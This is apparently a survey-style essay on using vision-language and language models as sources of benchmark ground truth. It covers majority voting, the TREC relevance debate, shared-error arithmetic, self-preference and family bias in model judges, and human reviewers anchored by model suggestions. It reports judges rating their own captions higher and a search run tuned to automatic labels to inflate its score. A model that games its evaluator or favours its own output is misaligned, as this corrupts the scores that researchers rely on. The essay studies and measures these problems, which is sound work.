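Lyu and colleagues ran something close to the relabelling step. They wrote prompts that expressed a cultural value through a visible detail, and used four generators to make pictures from them. A panel of VLMs, which saw the pictures but not those details of the prompts, then tried to identify the value. It succeeded on 56% to 90% of pictures, depending on the value, compared with 17% to 51% for pictures from neutral prompts. Only one of the six values reached Hansen's 90%.

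Some of the failures came from the generators, two of which drew a composed speaker when the prompt asked for a nervous one reading word for word from a script. Others came from the panel, which recognised a need for certainty in one picture of a teacher filling in a rigid timetable but missed it in another. An image test would therefore reject some good labels because the generator could not draw them.

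Comparing features would also cause problems. Ruck and colleagues found that even convincing night edits lay far from real night photographs in CLIP's features, probably because overall colour and brightness dominate them. The difference between an interesting and a dull photograph of the same harbour may barely affect those features. An image version would also fail to detect a shifted concept. If a VLM and a generator both equate "interesting" with "colourful", the VLM will pick colourful photographs, the generator will produce colourful images, and the label will pass.

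### Agreement among several models

A simpler check is to ask several VLMs and use the majority label. This works well if the models' mistakes are independent. Three models that are each right on 80% of yes/no questions would then produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), and all three would be wrong on only 0.8% of questions. If they always made the same mistakes, the majority would still be right only 80% of the time, and every wrong answer would be unanimous.

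The main objection is that a researcher cannot tell from agreement which of these situations they are in. VLMs learn from much the same web images and captions, so some shared mistakes are likely. Hansen cites work on text by Ludwig and colleagues and by Reiss, who argue that language models' errors need not centre on the true value. If they do not, averaging more models does not bring the result closer to it. Zheng and colleagues found that four VLMs agreed with one another much more when they answered checklists than when they gave marks. That makes checklists more reliable, but the best of those VLMs still reached a kappa of only 0.64 with people.

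When models disagree, a majority vote can discard useful information. In the weather study, kappa was 0.69 between Claude and GPT-4o but only 0.37 and 0.45 between each of them and Gemini. Gemini accepted 44% of the edited pictures, against 76% for Claude and 72% for GPT-4o, yet it accepted 99.4% of the real photographs, more than either of the others. Ruck and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have detected flaws that the other two missed. If they are right, Gemini was the best judge, and a majority vote would have overruled it whenever the other two agreed.

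Rankings are more reliable than individual labels. Ruck and colleagues got the same ranking of the four generative tools whether they used Gemini alone, the other two VLMs, or all three. When Zheng and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 as the grader, the top three generators kept their places, but the next three, which were within 1.3 points of one another, changed order. Defenders add that errors in the reference have little effect on a ranking if they lower every model's score by the same amount, which is no longer true when some of those models share the errors.

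A panel can also fail because its members start from the same incomplete information. Lyu and colleagues used two procedures in which three VLMs voted on whether a picture supported a value, and two votes were enough. In the first, VLMs listed possible evidence from a description of the scene, without seeing the picture, and the voters could not add to the list. In the second, VLMs listed evidence after looking at the picture, and the voters could add more.

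On the same pictures, the procedure with the fixed list favoured tolerating uncertainty, while the one that drew evidence from the pictures favoured avoiding it. The panel with the fixed list had a kappa of only 0.20 with human reviewers on attitudes to uncertainty. Using three voters did not prevent the poor agreement, because all three lacked the same evidence. Lyu and colleagues decided which procedure to trust after nine people had reviewed the evidence for 60 pictures.

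## The case that model labels cannot be ground truth

Lyu and colleagues used people's answers to decide which of two VLM procedures to trust. Critics of model labels think human answers should always take precedence over a model's. They have made this argument most fully for document search, which deals with text, so how well it applies to images is a separate question.

Document search has a long-established way of making reference labels. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a yearly evaluation called TREC, in which research teams use their search systems to produce ranked lists of documents for the same queries. NIST pools the documents near the top of the lists, and human assessors mark how relevant each one is to its query. Those marks determine each list's score. In one early round, assessors spent more than 700 hours on 86,000 documents for 50 queries.

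### One more system's output

In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could do the assessors' job. GPT-4o, using a tool called UMBRELA, labelled the passages that 77 runs had returned, and the researchers compared its labels with NIST's on 27 queries. The two sets of labels ranked the runs in nearly the same order (Kendall correlation 0.89). The researchers concluded that automatic labels can replace manual ones for comparing systems.

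Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reject that conclusion. They argue that a document is relevant if it helps a person who is trying to find something out, so a relevance label has meaning because a person with such a task gave it. A language model that scores a document's relevance to a query does the same thing as a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results by predicted relevance, and only the researcher's use of the score differs. On this view, close agreement with people shows that the model is a good search system, which belongs among the systems being evaluated.

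Programs that label relevance and programs that re-rank results are close to interchangeable. Clarke and Dietz sorted the results of every submitted run by UMBRELA's labels, and the runs consistently scored higher on human labels than before. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) reports the reverse experiment, in which re-rankers supplied the labels. The re-rankers equalled or beat UMBRELA's agreement with NIST's assessors in about 40% of comparisons, and equalled or beat its ranking of systems in about half.

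Ian Soboroff of NIST, who co-wrote the 2024 study that Clarke and Dietz criticise, had already pointed out in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that no system can score higher than the answer key. Suppose a labelling model gets 90 of 100 yes/no labels right. A model that gets all 100 right will agree with it on only 90, while an exact copy of the labelling model will agree on all 100. Human labels impose a ceiling too, as Soboroff accepts, but search systems are meant to reach human performance. Labels from a model set the ceiling at that model's ability, which a newer model may soon pass.

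Soboroff also weakens the contrast between people and models. Assessors only predict whether a document would belong in a report that they never write. They therefore stand in for real searchers, though with much better justification than a model has.

### Both sides in 2023

The dispute goes back at least to 2023. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) set out the case for model labels, the case against and a compromise. The arguments in favour were low cost and consistency, which defenders of model labels still cite, and the ability of models to work in many languages.

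Their main objection was that "LLMs are not people". Relevance is subjective, and even one person's view of it changes over time. They also considered the reply that a label's source hardly matters if nobody can tell a model's label from a person's. People disagree about relevance too, but this rarely affects the comparison between systems unless the disagreements have a systematic cause. A model's departures from human judgement may well be systematic, and researchers can't inspect the model to find out.

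This answer makes the question partly empirical. If a model's departures from human judgement were small and random, its labels would rank systems well enough, even though people would still define what the labels should match. The grounding argument settles who is right when a person and a model disagree about something that depends on people's responses, but not how often they disagree or whether the disagreements affect a comparison.

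In a pilot by Faggioli and colleagues, GPT-3.5 relabelled 10,828 passages from an earlier TREC evaluation for about 112 US dollars, or one cent each, compared with 25 cents for a human label in a similar project. Its kappa with the assessors was 0.26, compared with 0.52 between two sets of human labels in an earlier comparison. The model's labels and the human labels still produced similar leaderboards, with the same run in first place, but the model's labels showed statistically significant differences between fewer pairs of runs (65%, compared with 72% for human labels). Yang and Lin later ran this kind of test on images with GPT-4V.

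Most of the eleven did not think full automation was the best path to credible research. They preferred to have models help human assessors, for example by summarising documents.

### Picking the best system

A researcher who proposes a new method usually wants to know whether it beats the best existing ones. Model labels can fail to show this even when the correlation over the whole leaderboard is high. In this invented example, ten models predict which photographs people find interesting.

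| Model | Score on people's labels | Score on a VLM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 76 |
| B | 74 | 78 |
| C | 73 | 80 |
| D | 68 | 70 |
| E | 65 | 68 |
| F | 62 | 65 |
| G | 60 | 62 |
| H | 57 | 59 |
| I | 54 | 56 |
| J | 51 | 52 |

Ranking the models by the VLM's labels reverses the order of the top three and leaves the rest unchanged. Only 3 of the 45 pairs of models are ranked in the opposite order, so Kendall's correlation is (42 − 3) / 45, or 0.87. A researcher with only the VLM's labels would still choose C, the weakest of the three leading models. Adding ten more weak models in the right order would raise the correlation to 0.97 without improving the labels. Among the top five models alone, the correlation is 0.40.

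Clarke and Dietz found the same pattern in the TREC data. The correlation was 0.89 over all runs but 0.51 among the top 20, where the two sets of labels ordered about a quarter of the pairs of runs differently. The top run on UMBRELA's labels ranked fifth on human labels, and the top run on human labels ranked sixth on UMBRELA's.

Some of that drop would occur with any labels, because the top runs had similar scores and assessors had judged only 27 queries. A second group of assessors might also have reordered the top 20, but nobody knows by how much, because Upadhyay and colleagues had no budget for a second set of human labels.

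A 2001 experiment by Soboroff and two colleagues suggests why model labels may penalise the best systems most. They marked random documents from the TREC pools as relevant and ranked the retrieval systems on those labels, which made the best systems look like the worst. Other researchers later explained that random selection favours documents that many systems have found, whereas the best systems find relevant documents that the others miss. Model labels are far better than random ones, but if the labelling model misses the same things as a typical system, it will also penalise a system that finds them.

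Newer evidence is more favourable to model labels. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes labels from several models together, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same two runs finished first and second on both the human and the automatic labels, and the same ten runs filled the top ten. Within the top ten, 11 of the 45 pairs changed places, which gives a correlation of 0.51. However, the human scores for these runs ranged only from 0.63 to 0.69, and assessors had judged only 22 queries. Model labels can therefore identify the best run, but they remain a poor guide to the order of runs with similar scores.

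Agreement on existing systems may also be weak evidence of agreement on better ones that come later. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a list of common mistakes in this kind of evaluation, includes testing labels only on old systems when the labels are meant to identify the best future ones.

### How far the argument applies to images

The grounding argument is strongest for subjective attributes, because viewers' responses are the truth and a VLM can only predict them. Those responses are a firmer ground truth than the judgments of TREC assessors, who predict what a searcher would need. In Abdullahu and Grabner's comparison, GPT-4o is the best of several predictors of people's choices, and Clarke and Dietz would also classify it as a predictor.

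The strength of this argument depends on how researchers word the question. Someone who says how interesting *most people* would find a photograph is making a prediction, as a VLM does, and the VLM may predict better. The argument also casts doubt on some human labels, because Abdullahu and Grabner's low-paid workers may not have responded as people do to photographs they have chosen to look at.

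The argument is much weaker for countable objects, such as the cars in a photograph, because anyone can settle a disagreement by counting again. The human label may be the wrong one, as some of POPE's were. Soboroff's ceiling still applies, because a wrong label penalises a model that answers correctly, whether a person or a model made the mistake.

Deciding whether a caption fits an image falls between these cases, because most of the content is checkable but people still differ over borderline matches. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026) tested six models on finding the best images for 100 captions and the best captions for 100 images. People and o3, an OpenAI model, then marked each of the top ten results as correct or incorrect. On a sample with three annotators, o3's kappa with each annotator was 0.57 to 0.61, while the annotators' kappa with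 one another was 0.64 to 0.68. The paper describes o3 as close to an additional annotator but not interchangeable with one, and uses human labels as the reference wherever they are available.

The same model ranked first on people's labels and on o3's, both when searching for images and when searching for captions. Another model ranked fifth on people's labels and second on o3's when searching for images, though with 100 queries that could be due to chance. The existing benchmark labels were much worse than o3's because they listed only a few of the correct matches. On those labels, a model's first result was correct for 6% to 21% of queries, compared with 54% to 90% on people's labels and 46% to 84% on o3's. When the content can be checked and the existing labels are incomplete, a model's labels can be the better reference.

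### Model labels as an instrument

Some researchers take an intermediate view, that a model's labels are useful once someone has checked them against people's labels for the purpose at hand. Soboroff accepts a version of this, in which a model can supply the answer key if it has human relevance labels that the scored systems lack. He cites earlier work in which a program learned from the assessors' labels and then labelled documents that they had not reached. Faggioli and colleagues had pointed out that people remain essential if a model's advantage comes from human labels. The intermediate view accepts this, since its method already depends on human labels.

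People add little if they only work on a model's output. In the 2024 TREC study, assessors edited UMBRELA's labels for some queries, and for others they skipped the passages it had rejected. Neither method brought the ranking of systems noticeably closer to the fully manual ranking, although the study tested each method on different queries. The intermediate view needs independent human labels, which can reveal mistakes that everyone using the model's output would otherwise inherit.

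Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, found such a mistake in text. They collected 900 answers that three small language models had given to factual questions, and one person marked each answer as factually correct or not. A second person independently marked 300 of them, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.81. Seven language models then labelled the answers, using short reference answers.

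The researchers distinguished faithfulness from factual correctness. An answer is unfaithful to the reference if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support. It is factually incorrect only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore unfaithful but factually correct. The study was about factual correctness, but its first prompt was worded in terms of faithfulness, as labelling methods in this field often are.

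With that prompt, GPT-5.4's labels had kappas of 0.31, 0.24 and 0.02 with the human labels on the three models' answers. In the worst case, it wrongly flagged 144 of the 147 answers the annotator had accepted. Once the prompt stated the intended criterion, the kappas rose to 0.78, 0.77 and 0.62. Even with the first prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.69 to 0.74, and the smaller GPT-5-nano also beat GPT-5.4, so a more capable model's labels aren't necessarily closer to what the researcher meant.

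The instructions were partly at fault, and better wording largely fixed the error. But the researchers could measure the error only because they had human labels for the criterion they cared about. A VLM that grades captions against a short reference caption could make the same mistake by penalizing a caption for mentioning a kayak that is in the photograph but not in the reference.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) argues against treating language models' judgments as final in evaluation, yet Wahi used a model to produce ground truth. The task was to score the quality of code in 54 directories. Senior engineers scored 15 of them and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 of the engineers' on average, and used it to score the other 39 because "the alternative was having no benchmark at all".

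Wahi discloses the arrangement and warns that most of the benchmark measures agreement with a calibrated model rather than with people. The average error of 0.3 comes from the directories used for tuning, so the error on the other 39 is probably larger. Scoring models only on the engineers' 15 directories would avoid that problem, but 15 are too few to distinguish models of similar quality.

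## Circular evaluation: when the reference and the scored model share errors

Wahi's tuned model supplied the reference scores for most of that benchmark, so any scored model that made the same mistakes would have gained from them. Evaluation is circular when the reference and a scored model share errors, because each shared error counts as a success. Even a good labelling model can cause this. The damage depends on how much its errors overlap with those of each scored model, which is easiest to work out for yes/no labels.

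### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose the reference is wrong on a share r of the images, a scored model is wrong on a share e, and both are wrong on a share j. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the two agree whenever both are wrong. They also agree whenever both are right, which happens on 1 − r − e + j of the images. The model's score against the reference is therefore

s = 1 − r − e + 2j

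If the errors are independent, j equals r × e. With a reference that errs on 20% of images, the score is 0.8 − 0.6e. Each extra point of error lowers a model's score by only 0.6 points, so the scores are too low and the gaps between models are too small, but the better model still scores higher. The same is true of any reference that is right more than half the time and whose errors are independent of the models' errors.

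Suppose two models are scored on the same 1,000 images. Model A errs on 20% of the images, independently of the reference. Model B errs on 25%, and on 15% of all images both it and the reference are wrong. The table also includes a model that never errs.

| | Both right | Only reference wrong | Only model wrong | Both wrong | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 640 | 160 | 160 | 40 | 80% | 68% |
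| Model B | 700 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 75% | 85% |
| Perfect model | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 80% |

Model B is worse than model A but scores 17 points higher. It also scores higher than the perfect model, so the ceiling that Soboroff described applies only to models that do not share the reference's errors. A model scores higher than a perfect one when the reference shares more than half of the model's errors.

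Far less overlap than this is enough to change the ranking. By chance alone, B and the reference would both be wrong on 50 images. If they were both wrong on 65, B would tie with A. In general, the worse model scores higher when the share of images that it and the reference both get wrong exceeds the same share for the better model by more than half the gap in accuracy. For a gap of 5 points, that is 2.5% of the images.

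Error rates alone do not determine how often two models are wrong together. The missing quantity is the correlation ρ between their errors, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out for pairs of language models judging whether statements are true:

j = re + ρ √(r(1 − r)) √(e(1 − e))

In the example, B's errors have a correlation of 0.58 with the reference's, and 0.09 would be enough for B to tie with A. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the text answers of two models. If every scored model had that correlation with the reference, A would score 76% and B 74%, so A would still rank above B. Shared errors distort a ranking when some models share more of them with the reference than others do.

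Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the older test detects half of all true cases and never gives a false alarm, and the new test detects 80%. If the two tests miss patients independently, a study that uses the older test as the reference will correctly estimate the new test's detection rate at 80%. The estimate rises to 96% if the tests' results among sick patients have a correlation of 0.4. Some statistical methods are designed to correct for an imperfect reference, but all of those simulated in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* performed poorly when the two tests' errors depended on each other.

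### An early case: where was the camera?

This problem arose in computer vision before VLMs existed. In camera re-localisation, a program estimates a camera's position and orientation from a photograph. People are bad at judging these by eye, so most benchmarks use reference values computed by an algorithm, known as "pseudo ground truth". Common algorithms either reconstruct the scene by matching points across many ordinary photographs or track the camera with a depth sensor.

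Brachmann, Humenberger and colleagues (2021), in *On the Limits of Pseudo Ground Truth in Visual Camera Re-localisation*, took two popular sets of indoor scenes whose reference positions came from depth tracking and computed a second set of positions for the same images by matching points. When they scored the same methods against both references, the ranking nearly reversed. A modern learned method beat a classical one almost ten years older on one reference and lost to it on the other. Each method did better on the reference produced by an algorithm similar to its own, because it could reproduce that algorithm's small imperfections.

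Each reference was more accurate on the kind of error that its own algorithm minimises, so neither was the wrong one. Brachmann and colleagues thought the differences between them were too subtle to notice by eye. Researchers had attributed the success of learned methods indoors to the scenes, where blank walls make points hard to match. The choice of reference could also explain it, but nobody had tested this.

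Such labels are still in use. *ImLoc* (2026) shows two photographs that point matching placed at nearly the same position, although they are of different, similar-looking parts of a building. It suggests that benchmarks also determine positions from laser scans and motion sensors, which don't fail in the same way as a program that only compares photographs.

### "Affect all models equally"

Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) give the clearest statement of the defenders' argument about rankings in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, which describes a text benchmark. They argue that errors in the reference answers "affect all models equally and therefore do not distort rankings". OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini wrote the benchmark's 57,750 engineering questions and their reference answers. Seven language models answered about a tenth of the questions, and three others graded each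 answer from 1 to 5 against the reference.

In the arithmetic above, that is true only if every model shares the same proportion of the reference's errors. Models A and B were scored against the same reference, which lowered one's score and raised the other's. In ERI, GPT-5, which comes from the same developer and series as the model that wrote the answers, came first with a mean of 4.48, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 at 4.30.

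Naser and colleagues also say that the models that wrote, answered and graded the questions share no training pipeline. But GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini are related, and three of the seven scored models were related to one of the graders, which were GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small 3.

They also point out that the top three models all scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions, and reason that if a reference answer were wrong, at least one of the models would have lost marks. But if all three made the same mistake as the reference, the question would still count as validated. For the same reason, the share of wrong reference answers could be higher than 1.7%, the share of questions on which these models scored 3 or less, which the paper treats as an upper limit.

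GPT-5 may still be the best of the seven models. The ranking was the same with all three graders, so a grader favouring related models doesn't explain GPT-5's lead, but all three used the same reference answers. If repeating a mistake in the reference earned a model two or three points more than answering correctly, GPT-5 would have had to repeat such mistakes on 6% to 9% more of the questions than Claude Sonnet 4 did for shared errors to explain its lead over that model. That would be a lot, but only people checking a sample of the reference answers could rule it out, and the researchers leave this to future work. GPT-5's lead of 1.5 points over the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, is too wide for shared errors to explain.

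The general claim already has a counterexample in images. In Abdullahu and Grabner's experiment, one model clearly beat its rival when scored against GPT-4o's labels, but the two were level when scored against human labels.

### When a VLM grades its own output

A scored model can share the reference's errors because it produced the labels, belongs to the same family as the model that did, or was trained on them. The most obvious case is a VLM that grades its own captions. People who review a model's suggestions can also carry that model's errors into the reference.

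In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), 12 VLMs each wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 photographs. The VLMs were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ten open models, including Qwen2.5-VL and three versions of LLaVA. Each VLM then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with a set of human captions for comparison and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

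A VLM that gives its own captions high marks may simply write good captions, and some VLMs are more generous than others. DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average of 0.82 on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, while Molmo gave 0.49. The researchers' method, Philautia-Eval, removes both effects from a table of average scores with one row for each VLM that wrote captions and one column for each VLM that graded them:

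1. Within each column, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. This puts strict and generous graders on the same scale.
2. Within each row of the result, do the same. This removes the quality of the captions, since every entry in the row concerns the same captions.

A VLM's self-preference score is the entry for its ratings of its own captions. A score of 1 means that it rated them one standard deviation higher than the 12 graders did on average.

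All 12 scores were positive, both with and without the human captions. If each sign were a coin toss, the chance of that would be 1 in 4,096. With the human captions, the scores ran from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.55 for GPT-4o to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.02 for InternVL2.5. No entry in a row of 12 can exceed about 3.3, so the other graders must have given InternVL2.5's captions nearly the same rating, and InternVL2.5 must have rated them much higher. Removing the human captions raised some scores, such as GPT-4o's (to 1.08), and lowered others, such as Gemini's (to 1.84).

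Koyama and colleagues suspect that a VLM gives high marks to wording it would be likely to produce. Their examples also point to a simpler cause. A VLM that misreads a photograph when it writes a caption will probably misread it again when it grades, so the error can pass even if the model has no bias toward its own wording. DeepSeek-VL2 described a bow as a blowgun and gave its caption 0.94, well above its own average. LLaVA-1.5 described rice crispy balls as marshmallows and gave its caption 0.93. Gemini 2.5 Pro described beehives and a beekeeper in a picture of wood and gave its caption full marks.

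Each row averages to zero, so a score measures how far one grader departs from the other 11, not how far it departs from the truth. If all 12 VLMs overrated Gemini's captions by the same amount, Gemini's self-preference score would be zero. The score also depends on who else is in the panel. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so far below everyone else (−3.25) that it raised the standard deviation for the whole row. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL's self-preference score nearly doubles to 0.93. Because the scores count standard deviations, they don't show how many points of a caption's mark are due to bias.

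*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), a study of text, avoids these problems by using human scores as a baseline. Nine language models answered 596 prompts. Three trained people rated each answer, and the nine models also rated the answers. The researchers then estimated how much higher each model rated its own answers than other models' answers with the same human score. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower.

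Self-preference is common, especially among strong commercial models, but the uniform result for the 12 VLMs does not show that it is universal. The effect on text was modest, at around 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.9 and 1. However, the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so a bias this small can change which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

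### Models from the same family

Even if no model grades itself, related models may share its errors. Four of Koyama and colleagues' VLMs contain a Qwen language model, and nine of the 12 scores they gave one another's captions were above the average grader's. Twelve coin tosses would give at least nine heads about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is clearer for LLaVA-1.5, which scored its two successors 1.40 and 1.30 standard deviations above the average grader. One of them reuses part of LLaVA-1.5's network and some of its training data. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also scored each other much higher than the average grader did, although they come from different companies. The researchers couldn't tell why, since OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data.

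The evidence from text is stronger. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare pairs of answers written by other models from those families. Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst, which made the Qwen judge seem heavily biased, favouring Qwen's answers over the others by 16 points, and the Yi judge seem neutral. The researchers therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three, a gap of 7.6 points. The gap for Yi was also 7.6 points, and across the four families it ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

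This measure is also relative, but the researchers checked it against human verdicts on 248 pairs, and accounting for those verdicts did not change the family effect. Much of the effect was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge. Each word fragment of an answer from the judge's own family was about twice as probable to the judge as one from another family. It is still unclear whether that familiarity causes the higher marks, because some property of the answers could make them both predictable and highly rated.

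Spiliopoulou and colleagues found family bias among the GPT and Claude models but none among the Llama and Mistral ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. A Llama VLM and a Llama language model chose the same wrong option 97% of the time, which suggests that a VLM can inherit mistakes from the language model inside it. Agreement was also higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A stronger labelling model may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them with the strongest scored models.

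Choosing a labelling model from a different family than the scored model helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open language models on true and false statements, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were more correlated within families (0.36) than across them (0.26). But two models from the same family accepted the same false statement only slightly more often than two from different families (9.8% of the time versus 8.9%), and another classifier reversed this difference. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family is a poor predictor of which two models will share errors.

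Gorbett and colleagues asked whether a second model would catch the first one's mistakes. When ranking models, even a small difference in error correlation can matter. If the errors of model A in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.26 with the reference's errors, and those of model B had a correlation of 0.36, A would score 76.3% and B 77.5%, so the worse model would rank higher.

### Training on the labels

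A scored model can share errors with a labelling model from a different family if it was trained on that model's output, as Abdullahu and Grabner's small rankers were. In document search, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes a loop in which a search system learns to return whatever the labelling model labels relevant and then scores well for doing so. Its experiments on two TREC collections show language models favouring search systems that also use a language model to rank documents.

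Deliberate tuning can also inflate scores. Balog and colleagues cite a search run, discussed by Clarke and Dietz, whose makers designed it with the automatic labels in mind. It ranked 5th on those labels and 28th on human ones. Anyone who knows which VLM supplies a benchmark's reference labels could tune a vision model to them in the same way.

Human labels cause the same problem when models have trained on them. ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, gives each photograph one of 1,000 categories, and many of its labels are wrong or incomplete. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues had people relabel 31,250 of its test images, listing every category that appeared in each. The original label was missing from the new list for nearly one image in ten.

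With the corrected labels, EVA-02, the best of the classifiers trained on ImageNet, went from 90.1% to 90.0%, while GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. The gap between them shrank from nearly 14 points to under 8. The effect is clearest on the 1,894 images that showed a single category and had originally been mislabeled, where EVA-02 scored 27% and GPT-4o scored 38%. EVA-02 ranked first of 13 models overall but twelfth on these images. It had learned ImageNet's labeling errors in training, and predictions that repeated those errors had counted as correct under the original labels.

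Some of GPT-4o's gain comes from more lenient scoring. Any category on the new list counts as correct, and if an image fits none of the categories, every answer counts as correct. This leniency doesn't affect the comparison on the 1,894 mislabelled images.

### People who review a model's suggestions

Many researchers try to avoid this circularity by having people check a model's labels, as Zhong and colleagues did with the reference reports for SenseBench, but people may accept what they are shown. The best experiment on this used text. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 annotators tagged excerpts from community conversations, mostly about COVID-19 vaccination in New York. The task was subjective, with tags such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "getting back to normal". Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

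Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw tags that GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B had suggested, either as a line of text or already highlighted in the form. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided annotators' tags and 0.79 against the tags from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. Each model was scored on the same output both times, and people made the final decision on every reference tag.

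The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Unaided annotators marked "basing decisions on data" as a reason for getting vaccinated in 4 of the 200 New York excerpts, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions marked it in 19. Only 8% of the tags that GPT-4 suggested were chosen by all five unaided annotators, compared with 38% when the form highlighted those tags in advance. Researchers normally treat agreement between annotators as a sign of reliable labels, but here it came partly from annotators seeing the same suggestions.

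The suggestions also did not save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although part of the increase came from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Annotators who had seen suggestions felt more confident and did not fail simple checks of understanding more often than the others, so those checks would not have revealed the problem.

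The suggestions may have improved the labels by drawing attention to themes that people had overlooked. Annotators working without suggestions did not agree closely with one another, so their majority label is an imperfect reference too. Schroeder and colleagues can't determine whether the labels improved, because a subjective tag has no independent correct answer. Even so, a score of 0.79 doesn't measure how well GPT-4 predicts the labels people would choose without suggestions, which is usually what a researcher wants to know.

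Model suggestions have a better record when the answer can be checked. Kisel and colleagues' labelling tool showed annotators the 20 categories that models ranked most likely for each image, because annotators couldn't be expected to remember all 1,000. The researchers say this prevented many omissions while "potentially introducing bias". An object that the models had missed was less likely to be included in the new labels.

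In a second round, annotators went back to about 1,500 difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels. They saw GPT-4o's answer, the original label, the first-round label and another model's answer, without knowing which was which. In about half of the cases with a single label, they replaced that label with GPT-4o's answer or added the answer to it. They could check the photograph again and notice, for example, a category they had overlooked. Hiding the source of each answer removed one reason to defer to the model.

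That makes GPT-4o useful for finding mistakes, but the procedure still can't produce a neutral reference for scoring GPT-4o. Annotators reviewed only images on which GPT-4o and the first-round label disagreed, so any mistake the two shared went uncorrected. Each label changed to match GPT-4o would also turn one of its errors into a success, and no change could turn a success into an error. A fair second round would include a random sample of the images on which the two agreed.

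### Reducing the bias and finding what remains

Koyama and colleagues tried to cancel self-preference by averaging several graders. They built their ensemble, Pomms, by adding VLMs one at a time and weighting each using 26,382 human ratings of captions. Their preferred version combines GPT-4o, InternVL2.5, Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2. Its self-preference score was 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o and 3.03 for InternVL2.5 without human captions. The ensemble also gave less extreme scores to captions from VLMs outside it.

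The five-member ensemble agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o alone. Its Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.564 against GPT-4o's 0.561 on one set, and 0.590 against 0.615 on another. A smaller ensemble of the first three VLMs had a self-preference score of 0.45 and a higher correlation on the second set, at 0.627. Some of the fall in self-preference was inevitable, because the measure compares each grader with the panel's average, and an average of five panel members will lie close to that. Like a majority vote, the ensemble also keeps any errors that its members share.

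Shared errors can sometimes be found without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a statement and, separately, its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, so if both models accept the pair, they share an error, whichever statement is true. Suppose the two models accept the same false statement in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The test finds those 6. In the other 4, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which looks the same as agreement on the right answer.

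The test therefore gives a minimum for the share of jointly accepted statements that are false. For the worst pairing that Gorbett and colleagues report, 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false, and the test could establish at least 11%. A researcher could apply it to images by asking a labelling VLM and a scored model whether the left street looks safer than the right one and, separately, whether the right looks safer than the left. But the test detects the fewest shared errors when the models are consistent, so two VLMs that both rate brightly painted streets as safe and never contradict themselves would pass it.

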